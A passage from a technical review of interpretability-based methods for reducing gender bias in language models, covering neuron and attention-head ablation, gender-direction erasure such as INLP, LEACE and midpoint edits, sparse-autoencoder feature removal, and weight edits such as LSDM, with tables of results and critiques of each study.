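| Llama-3.1-8B | Feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Most of these changes are in the intended direction, but they are very small. If sentences average 20 words, a rise of 0.17 points is about one extra feminine word in every 30 sentences. Even the largest change, 0.89 points, is about one extra word in every six sentences.

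You and colleagues argue that their method is more precise than two earlier ways of selecting neurons, which often changed the wrong terms. For instance, when they kept the neurons that the entropy method selected as feminine in Qwen, the share of feminine terms fell by 4 points. But for neutral rewrites in Qwen, the entropy method raised the share of neutral terms by 5.81 points and changed the other two shares by less than 0.2 points. On this test, it was more effective than the new method and nearly as precise.

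The results also depend heavily on the thresholds for selecting neurons. You and colleagues varied three thresholds one at a time on the smaller dataset, which gave 14 combinations. Only their default combination raised feminine terms while lowering the other two categories, and the rise was just 0.07 points. Small changes to the thresholds often reversed the effect, so a shift this small could easily be noise. The default's figures match Qwen's main results on that dataset, which suggests that both used the same test sentences. If You and colleagues chose the thresholds from this comparison, the main result is probably too favourable.

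Human ratings were more encouraging. Two annotators judged 200 outputs with the mask and 200 without it, not knowing which were which. The average share of outputs that kept the original meaning fell from 95.7% to 92.95% with the mask, but the annotators disagreed. By one annotator's ratings, the share rose from 98% to 100%, while by the other's it fell from 93.4% to 85.9%. Both found that the mask made the model produce the requested gender more often, and the average rose from about 86% to 97%.

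This improvement is hard to reconcile with the word counts. If a tenth of the sentences changed to the requested gender, and each gained two gendered words out of 20, the share of target terms would rise by about one percentage point, more than any rise in the experiment. The annotated sample may have been unusually favourable, or many sentences may have needed only one word changed.

Neither measure shows whether the mask reduces stereotypes, because the model always receives an explicit request for a gender. A test for stereotypes would leave the gender unspecified and check whether the edited model still makes nurses female. You et al. also didn't measure the model's perplexity or performance on unrelated tasks, so the mask's effect on its general abilities is unknown.

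### Attention heads

In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) looked for heads whose removal would make a classifier fairer. They trained BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model that imitates it, to identify people's occupations from short biographies. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often the classifier assigns an occupation to women and to men, given whether they really have it.

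Balancing the numbers of women and men in the training data reduced the average difference from 0.42 to 0.13. Removing heads was less useful. Its effect on fairness varied most for rare occupations with very unequal numbers of women and men, and different heads mattered each time Leteno and colleagues retrained the model. They concluded that gender bias is not located in a specific head and advised against removing heads, since this could seriously harm performance.

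The experiment is weak evidence against the existence of biased heads, because each test removed the same-numbered head from every layer. BERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so each test removed 12 of its 144 heads. Heads that share a number have no particular connection, and a biased head could easily go unnoticed among 11 others. Rare occupations also have few test biographies. Paralegals make up 0.44% of the full dataset, and only about 16% of them are men, so some of the variation between heads is probably sampling error.

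*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more precise experiment on three language models specialised for translation. One of its English sentences is "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because she helped clean the room". An Italian translation has to give the housekeeper a masculine or feminine article, and the correct choice depends on whether the sentence contains "he" or "she".

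Manna and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much attention they paid to the pronoun while the model wrote the translated profession. They then set the outputs of the top heads to zero, adding one head at a time up to 20. They tested only sentences where the unedited model preferred the correct article. The table shows how often the model switched to preferring the wrong article in Italian, roughly where removing more heads made little further difference.

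| Model | Heads set to zero | Wrong after "she" | Wrong after "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

The results in French and Spanish were similar, with error rates of 19% to 79% after "she" and 0.6% to 8% after "he". Zeroing up to 20 random heads made almost no difference, so the errors don't seem to come from general damage to the model. Forms that went against a stereotype were usually more likely to become wrong than those that fitted one.

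A neutral value can increase bias, as the difference between "she" and "he" shows. When Manna and colleagues replaced the pronoun with "they", the three models chose masculine forms in 73% to 93% of their Italian, French and Spanish translations. Zeroing the heads had a similar effect to hiding the pronoun, and the models defaulted to masculine forms.

Manna and colleagues wanted to find out how the models use pronouns, and did not propose zeroing these heads to reduce bias. Their results are a good reason not to zero them in a translation model, because the heads carry information about gender that is explicit in the sentence, and users need the model to preserve it.

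### Connections between components

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* edits individual connections between components. This is in principle more selective than zeroing a head, because editing a connection changes only what one later component receives from the head, whereas zeroing removes the head's output from everything that comes later.

The replacement values come from a neutral version of each prompt. For "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", the neutral version replaces "doctor" with "broadcaster", the profession for which the models' predictions were most evenly balanced. The values therefore vary from prompt to prompt, and the method requires running the model on two versions of each one.

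The next table shows the changes after replacing the activations on the connections most important for bias. Each range covers two prompt templates. The model judges whether sentences are acceptable English in the grammar test, and identifies names of people, places and organisations in the naming test.

| Model | Connections edited | Gender bias | Grammar test | Naming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
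| GPT-2 small | 400 | −20% to −22% | −0.7% to −2.6% | −2.7% to −2.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 1,000 | −1% to −3% | −6% to −10% | −0.2% to −1.2% |
| Llama-2 | 3,000 | −25% to −29% | −6% to −7% | −4% to −6% |

The edit substantially reduced bias in GPT-2 small with little loss of general performance. In Llama-2, it reduced bias slightly more, but the loss was greater. In GPT-2 large, it harmed grammar judgements more than it reduced bias. The bias measure adds up the probabilities of words associated with men among the ten most likely next words, so it can fall when the model shifts towards words associated with women, neutral words or words that don't fit the sentence.

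*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* attributes the losses to connections that serve both bias and ordinary language tasks. That is plausible, but the replacement values may also contribute. On the grammar and naming tests, these values came from an altered version of each test sentence, so the edit removed true information and gave the model false information. Replacing the activations with constants would help distinguish these explanations.

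### Does editing more components cost more?

The number of edited components is a poor guide to how much general performance drops. Zeroing two general neurons damaged Llama-7B far more than zeroing 50 well-chosen ones. The number of words at which an edit applies can matter more than the number of components. In the LSTM that De Cao and colleagues edited, changing an average of 3.3 units at every word was far more disruptive than changing 5.7 at a single word.

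As an edit extends further down a given ranking of components, general performance probably suffers more, while each added component tends to reduce bias less. Yu and Ananiadou found that the ten neurons with the highest average scores were among the 300 most important in more than 60% of individual sentences. This figure fell to about 30% as they took more neurons from the ranking. Later additions therefore help with fewer sentences, but each may still have other functions that the edit disrupts.

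There is little direct evidence on how quickly general performance falls as more components are edited. Yu and Ananiadou always edited 50 neurons. Manna and colleagues varied the number of heads but measured only gender. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, the number of connections increases with model size, so their effects can't be separated. A useful experiment would zero 1, 5, 10, 50 and 200 neurons from the same ranking and measure both bias and perplexity each time.

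So far, editing neurons seems to offer a better trade-off between bias and performance than editing whole heads. The best neuron edits reduced bias somewhat with almost no measured loss of performance, while Leteno and colleagues found no head that was consistently worth removing, and zeroing heads in translation models made feminine forms less accurate. But these experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion. One head experiment used classifiers trained for a particular task, the other used sentences in which the gender was explicit, and neither involved a search for a value that would balance the output.

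Another reason to expect zeroing neurons to work better than zeroing heads is that it is more selective. Zeroing a head in Llama-7B removes all 128 of its attention neurons, many of which may have nothing to do with gender. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed each head in turn, and removing head 7 in layer 18 reduced the gender gap the most. That head contains the attention neuron whose activation was 0.38 for "guard" and −0.41 for "nurse". Zeroing only that neuron might achieve much of the same benefit with less harm to general performance, but testing this would require comparing the two directly on the same model and tests.

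## Neutralising a gender direction or a learned feature

Zeroing a few neurons doesn't remove gender information that other components also carry. Another approach edits the hidden state, which combines the contributions of all earlier components. The edit changes it only along the gender direction, a line in activation space along which male and female inputs differ.

### Why gender may lie along a direction

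Later components read the hidden state by multiplying its entries by their own weights and adding up the results. A model therefore doesn't need to keep gender in a single entry. It can make hundreds of entries slightly higher for men and hundreds of others slightly lower, and a later component can recover gender by weighting the entries in the same pattern. A direction is a pattern of this kind. If u is the pattern as a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, then the position of an activation v along the direction is

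v·u = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + v₃u₃ + …

Many neurons and heads can contribute to a hidden state's position along the gender direction. In an invented example from D'Souza, 400 neurons push the hidden state in a stereotyped direction, but zeroing all of them reduces its position only from 1.0 to 0.5.

Researchers usually estimate the gender direction by subtracting the average activation on female inputs from the average on male inputs. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It seems only partly true of gender, since some gender information survives when an edit removes everything a linear method can find.

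### Removing the direction

The simplest edit subtracts the part of the activation that lies along u:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Neutralising a gender direction sets every activation's position along that direction to zero. Early work applied this to word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words, using directions such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

#### Repeated removal

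In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) argued that a few hand-picked directions miss most of the gender information. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

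On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", only reduced it to 80.7%. A small neural network, which can combine entries in non-linear ways, could still recover gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds.

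Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. That high count may be due more to their method, INLP, than to how gender is represented. Each round of INLP removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which usually differs from the direction between the two group averages, so some of the difference between the averages remains for the next classifier to use. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed the difference between the averages directly. A single projection was about as effective against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

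#### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If men and women have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. Belrose and colleagues show that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than the best classifier that ignores the activation. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual cross-entropy. They also show that equal averages are necessary for this result.

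Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance:

new x = x − W⁻¹PW(x − average x)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that is correlated with gender, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. With two genders, P picks out at most one direction. The formula subtracts the average from x before applying P, so the edit preserves the overall average activation.

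Both groups of researchers tested their methods by predicting a person's profession from the activation that BERT produces for their short biography. The gap in the table is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between the true positive rates for men and women.

| Edit | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, then retraining the profession classifier | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
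| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, then retraining the profession classifier | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

LEACE reduces the gap with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but about two thirds of the reduction disappears once the profession classifier is retrained. The gap can partly return because equal averages over the whole dataset don't guarantee equal averages within each profession. Suppose activations along some direction average 0 for male nurses, 3 for female nurses, 5 for male surgeons and 8 for female surgeons. If 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, both genders average 4 overall, but women average 3 higher than men in each profession.

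INLP may hold up better after retraining because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction between removing gender information overall and removing it within each category of a task. It also describes SPLINCE, a newer variant that stops linear classifiers from detecting gender but preserves the relationship between the activations and the task, such as predicting a profession.

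#### Editing every layer

Because later layers can restore what an edit removed, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to each layer in turn, recalculating it after each edit. They say INLP can't be used this way because it removes so many directions that applying it to several layers turns the model's output into gibberish. To erase part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully succeeding, while LEACE removed 17.

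Even LEACE can do great damage if the model relies on the erased concept. Erasing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Gender is a much narrower concept, so erasing it would probably do less damage, but Belrose and colleagues didn't test this in a model that generates text.

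### Moving the position to a midpoint

Zero is an arbitrary value for a direction, as it is for a single entry of the hidden state. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero and may express a concept to some degree rather than not at all. Their method, affine concept editing, instead measures positions from a reference point:

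v′ = v − (v·u)u + (r₋·u)u + α(r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the average activations of two groups, and u points from r₋ to r₊. Setting α to 0 moves every activation to the position of r₋, and setting it to 1 moves them all to the position of r₊. Marshall and colleagues wanted to switch a behaviour on or off, so they used one group as the reference point. For gender, the natural choice is α = ½, halfway between the male and female averages.

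The midpoint version has a simpler form:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

b = (r₊·u + r₋·u) / 2

This edit extends the midpoint setting from a single neuron to a direction. The term v·u − b is the activation's distance from the midpoint, and the edit subtracts that distance along u.

#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, with an average of (7, 6) on male inputs and (4, 2) on female inputs. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The male average's position along u is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9, and the female average's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The value of b is 6.5, halfway between them.

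Suppose "nurse" produces the activation (3.5, 3), with position 4.5. This is 2 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), which gives (4.7, 4.6). The table compares this edit with zeroing for "nurse" and a second word.

| | "nurse" | "plumber" |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3.5, 3.0) | (7.5, 5.0) |
| Position along u | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| After moving to the midpoint | (4.7, 4.6) | (6.3, 3.4) |
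| After zeroing the direction | (0.8, −0.6) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Distance moved to the midpoint | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Distance moved to zero | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Both edits make the two words identical along u and leave their difference at right angles to u unchanged, so they delete the same information. But zeroing moves the activations much further, to a region far from both group averages. It also moves "plumber" almost twice as far as "nurse", although the two words are equally far from the midpoint.

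LEACE avoids the same problem by using the overall average as its reference point. In this example, that average equals the midpoint of 6.5 only if the dataset is balanced. If 80% of the inputs were male, it would be 8.

### A test on résumé screening

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) contains the most realistic test of the midpoint edit. Models decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names and pronouns. The paper measured bias as the difference in interview rates between Black and white applicants, or between women and men.

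#### Bias that prompts didn't prevent

Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page and the job's location. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every model that showed bias favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Racial bias in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described a job at Meta. Gender bias followed a similar pattern but was generally smaller. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference in the three commercial models tested.

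Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

The direction of the bias varies between settings. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés adapted to Singapore, in which hobbies, languages and volunteer work hinted at ethnicity and gender. The models favoured signs of Chinese and Caucasian men. A midpoint edit has an advantage here because it moves both groups towards the same value, whereas an edit that pushes every activation towards "female" or "male" needs the right direction and strength for each situation.

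#### How the edit worked

Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from a separate set of short, synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. They chose this source partly to see whether the directions would carry over to real résumés, since Nguyen and Tan had found that directions for race generalised poorly between prompt templates. In each layer, they then:

1. averaged the activations over all words for each group, for example male and female applicants;
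2. subtracted one average from the other, and divided each entry of the result by that entry's standard deviation;
3. scaled the result to length 1 to get u;
4. calculated b as the midpoint of the two group averages along u;
5. applied the formula for v′ at every token while the model read the prompt and answered.

One method edits race and gender together, subtracting a separate correction for each. It was tested on only four open models because it needs access to a model's activations.

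The edit reduced bias to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when race was only implied. Unedited models favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black universities, and an edit using the race direction calculated from the synthetic scenarios removed most of this bias. This is good evidence that the direction represents more than particular names.

#### What it cost

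The table shows the effect on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and on the share of applicants that each model accepted.

| Model | MMLU | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% → 79.82% (−0.10) | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% → 75.19% (−0.48) | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% → 76.18% (−1.11) | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
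| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% → 69.48% (−3.71) | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell negligibly for two models but substantially for Gemma-3 12B. These drops include the effect of the race edit, so editing gender alone might lower scores less.

The acceptance rates show that the low bias scores didn't come from accepting or rejecting everyone. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in these rates under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias, but this can't easily explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. If two equal-sized groups differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to match the higher one adds only 6 points to the average. Even with a second gap of the same size for gender, the increase would be about 12. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone, which would matter to an employer even if the decisions were fair.

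#### Why zeroing crippled Gemma-3

Karvonen and Marks first tried setting the positions along the race and gender directions to zero. This worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations may be the cause.

This explanation fits the geometry. If the male average along u is 1,010 and the female average is 990, moving an activation from either average to the midpoint changes it by 10, but moving it to zero changes it by about 1,000. Zeroing therefore removes almost entirely a constant that both genders share, and later layers may depend on that constant. Models also rescale the hidden state according to its overall size, so removing a very large part can inflate everything else. Karvonen and Marks didn't test these mechanisms separately.

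Marshall and colleagues saw a similar failure with a concept unrelated to gender. When they zeroed its direction in RWKV v5, a recurrent network, the model produced strings of numbers and word fragments, but with the affine edit it produced coherent sentences.

#### An influence on decisions, not the concept of gender

Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop gender from influencing decisions, but did not try to erase the concept. They say that an edited model may still encode, for example, the fact that people associate nurses with caregiving.

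Their formula also leaves some linearly readable gender information. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but u no longer points exactly along the difference between the group averages. The edit makes the averages equal along u but leaves part of the difference in other directions. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear classifier can still use that part to predict gender.

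More recent experiments also show that changing a model's output does not necessarily erase gender from its hidden state. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited Llama-2-7B's final hidden state to make the model prefer words of the other gender. Three existing methods succeeded in 81% to 93% of cases, but new classifiers could identify the original gender with 89% to 99% accuracy, compared with 78% before any edit. A new non-linear method changed the preference in 99% of cases and reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 63%. It also made the person's profession harder to recover from the hidden state, with accuracy falling from 56.2% to 49.5%. When the model wrote longer text, a gentler version of the method removed all observed signs of the original gender with almost no loss of profession accuracy.

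Some gender cues may be especially hard to separate from useful information. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote requests for emails and job applications in styles that linguists associate with women or men. Requests with more hedges, such as "maybe", and more uses of "we" tended to get less formal and less sophisticated replies. Llama-3.2-3B's representations of these styles overlapped with those of male and female names, but also with other features of the text. Removing the shared information could therefore make the model worse at responding to a writer's tone.

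Karvonen and Marks also measured general performance with MMLU alone. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed race and gender directions from three other models and tested them on MMLU at three removal strengths, but with only 500 questions per condition. At 70% accuracy, a score from 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a loss as large as Gemma-3 12B's could be hard to detect.

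### Learned features

A gender direction averages over all the differences between the male and female inputs in a dataset. Sparse autoencoders can divide the hidden state into more specific directions without researchers first choosing which concepts to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + constant + error

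Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at a time. Features can far outnumber the entries in the activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses 64 times as many features as entries.

In the autoencoder that Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an encoder calculates the strength of each feature and replaces negative results with zero. A feature is at zero on most inputs, so zero is a more natural neutral value for a feature than for a gender direction. Zeroing a feature subtracts fᵢvᵢ (its strength times its direction) from the activation x, which changes nothing when the feature is inactive. Any gender information in the error term, the part of x that the autoencoder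 fails to reconstruct, remains. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, this term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

#### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested feature removal on a deliberately biased classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training biographies was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every example right by relying only on gender.

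Their method, SHIFT, first finds the features that most affect the classifier's answers, in this case 67 of them. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. The method doesn't need biographies of male nurses or female professors.

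The next table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four gender and profession groups with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Version | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
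| 55 neurons set to their averages | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender and made it much more accurate. After retraining on the original biased data, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The result is notable because the neurons used in the comparison had an advantage. Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced data, since they couldn't interpret individual neurons well enough to judge which were irrelevant.

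The neurons were set to their averages and the features to zero, so their results aren't fully comparable. Accuracy rose partly because the unedited classifier depended so heavily on gender. The results cover one task with two professions, so they don't show how removing the same 55 features would affect Pythia's ability to predict ordinary text.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applied a faster method to the same kind of task on three language models. The method achieved about the same profession accuracy as SHIFT and kept gender accuracy near 50%, using fewer features and much less computing time. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one very small model.

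#### Anthropic's feature-steering study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in a much more capable model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The features related to topics such as gender, discrimination, politics and neutrality. The researchers added a constant along each feature's direction, with strengths from −20 to 20, rather than holding the feature at a neutral value. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the side effects of changing features than about neutralising them.

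Performance on MMLU and on a medical question-answering test changed little between −5 and 5. Outside this range it fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

Within the range, the effects on bias were hard to predict. One feature, which the researchers labelled "gender bias awareness", responds to discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in text about age.

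An example in the appendix to Durmus and colleagues (2024) suggests how this could happen. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At steering strength 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. At strength 12, it rambled about men and women in elementary teaching. Steering the model toward the topic of gender bias seems to have made gender more prominent in its answers.

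Anthropic concludes from this more broadly that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably show how the feature affects the output. A label such as "gender bias" doesn't indicate whether turning the feature up will increase or reduce bias. The political features had similar side effects. Strengthening an anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while strengthening a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%.

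Two features about neutrality and balance gave better results. Strengthening either one tended to reduce all nine types of bias measured with BBQ. Raising the "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. But the overall bias score fell by only about 3%, and strengthening the neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy. Anthropic warns that its scores are noisy because they rely on ten sampled answers per question.

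It is still unclear whether learned features are better for steering than simpler directions. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used a different set-up and got much better results from autoencoder features, close to those of LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights. Both comparisons concern steering in general. A direct test on gender bias would need to apply a midpoint edit and feature removal to the same model, and measure both bias and general performance.

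## Retraining or rewriting the located components

Developers can change the weights of the components they have located and save the result as a new model, instead of overwriting activations on every run. They can retrain those components on selected text or calculate new weights with a formula.

### Run-time and permanent edits

Chintam and colleagues give two arguments against run-time edits. The edit must be repeated every time the model produces a word, and it is often unclear which words in the text it should cover, since the model needs gender information about many of them. A permanent edit avoids the first problem. The edited model works in any software that could run the original, and anyone who downloads it gets the edit.

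A run-time edit adds little computation. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) subtracts the part of a head's output that lies along four bias directions. For a head that outputs 128 numbers, this takes about 1,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 7 billion for a whole 7-billion-parameter model. The main inconvenience is that the model must run in software that can change its activations.

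A permanent edit doesn't always solve the second problem. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method against toxic language that multiplies a feed-forward network's output weights W by a matrix P, which removes the unwanted directions. If u is the list of neuron activations that W receives, then

(PW)u = P(Wu)

The left side is the permanent edit, and the right side is the run-time edit, which removes the same directions from the layer's output. The two are identical if the run-time edit applies to every token, so this kind of weight edit is more convenient but no more selective.

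Retraining a head is more flexible than holding it at a constant, because its activations still vary with the input and it can in principle treat "nurse" and "sister" differently. But retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to gender. A permanent edit is harder to switch off for a task such as translation, and later training can partly undo it. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found that after a debiasing edit to an image generator, further training of the whole model shifted the gender ratio in pictures of CEOs and farmers by 0.20.

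### Retraining ten attention heads

Chintam and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small on the balanced version of BUG, a collection of natural sentences that contain gendered pronouns. The balanced version has 25,844 sentences, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Each version of the experiment updated only some of the model's weights, for at most 20 passes through the text. Ten attention heads contain under 2% of the weights.

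The table gives averages over five runs. Positive bias figures are improvements relative to the original model.

| Weights retrained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | – | – |
| Whole model | 34.16 (+44.2%) | −1.4% | +4.6% |
| All attention layers | 28.22 (+19.1%) | −0.6% | +0.1% |
| Last four attention layers | 26.67 (+12.6%) | −0.2% | +4.2% |
| 10 random heads | 27.72 (+17.0%) | −0.2% | +1.9% |
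| 10 heads from top-k selection | 27.62 (+16.6%) | +3.5% | +1.4% |
| 10 heads from DiffMask+ | 27.84 (+17.5%) | +4.8% | +0.9% |

The results for heads from the ACDC search are identical to those for heads from top-k selection on every measure. The two searches didn't select exactly the same heads, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

Retraining the located heads was the only approach that improved the CrowS-Pairs score. Two of the broader approaches did better on WinoBias, but breadth alone can't explain this, since retraining all the attention layers had almost no effect.

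The improvements are also small in absolute terms. GPT-2 gave the stereotype a higher probability in 58% of CrowS-Pairs items before retraining and 55% to 56% after. On the Professions prompts, the figure fell from 84% to between 81% and 82%.

Retraining random heads raised perplexity about as much as retraining located ones, and the number of heads also mattered little. Retraining all 144 heads raised perplexity only about two percentage points more than retraining 10, while retraining the 48 heads in the last four layers raised it less than either. The training text is the most likely cause of the increase. BUG consists of single sentences about people, whereas WikiText consists of whole articles, and any set of heads may get worse at predicting the articles while adapting to the single sentences.

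The type of weights seems to matter as well. When Chintam and colleagues retrained the full ACDC circuit, which includes feed-forward networks and embeddings (the words' starting values), perplexity rose by 38.8%. It rose by no more than 19.1% when they retrained only attention. Retraining the same ten heads on ordinary text would be a useful control. If perplexity on WikiText still rose by 17%, balancing the pronouns would not be the cause. Mixing ordinary text into the training data might reduce the damage.

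### Calculating new weights

A formula can change the weights without training them on text. The two best-documented methods of this kind for reducing gender bias treat a feed-forward network's output matrix W as a memory. The neuron activations u are the key, and the output Wu is the value it returns. The aim is to change the values for keys that carry a stereotype and preserve the others.

#### LSDM

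Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Early feed-forward networks had a large effect at the last token of the profession word. Their method, LSDM (least square debias method), edits layers 3 to 8 as follows:

1. The model writes sentences about 299 professions. For each profession, Cai and colleagues keep 20 sentences after which "he" and "she" have very different probabilities.
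2. They record the key at the last token of the profession word.
3. An optimiser searches for a value that would make "he" and "she" equally likely, while preserving their combined probability and the probabilities of all other words.
4. A sample of Wikipedia text provides an estimate of the keys whose values should stay the same.
5. A formula gives the new weights for each layer in turn.

The neutral value in step 3 can differ between professions, so LSDM can correct "nurse" in one direction and "doctor" in the other, which a single constant cannot do.

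Let E hold the profession keys, V* their balanced values, and K the keys from ordinary text. The new weights W′ minimise

‖W′E − V*‖² + ‖W′K − WK‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures the remaining bias, and the second measures the disturbance to ordinary text. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′ = W + (V* − WE)Eᵀ(EEᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In the simplest case, every quantity is a single number. Suppose W is 2, a profession has the key 1 and should produce 1 instead of 2, and ordinary text has the key 3 and should still produce 6. The formula gives W′ = 1.9, so the profession's value only falls from 2 to 1.9. When the keys are longer lists of numbers, they can point in different directions, and the edit can then correct one value without changing the other. The formula works well only if the keys for professions point in different enough directions from those for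 ordinary text.

LSDM spreads the correction over six layers, 3 to 8. It is designed to make a sixth of the correction in layer 3, a fifth of the remainder in layer 4, and so on until it makes the rest in layer 8.

Cai and colleagues tested LSDM on five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, measuring bias as the absolute gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". They report an average reduction of 71.4%, but the individual results they list average only about 59% (50% on WinoGender, 60% on WinoBias and 67% on the Professions prompts). Training the same number of weights on the same sentences with the same balanced target reduced the gap by about 44%.

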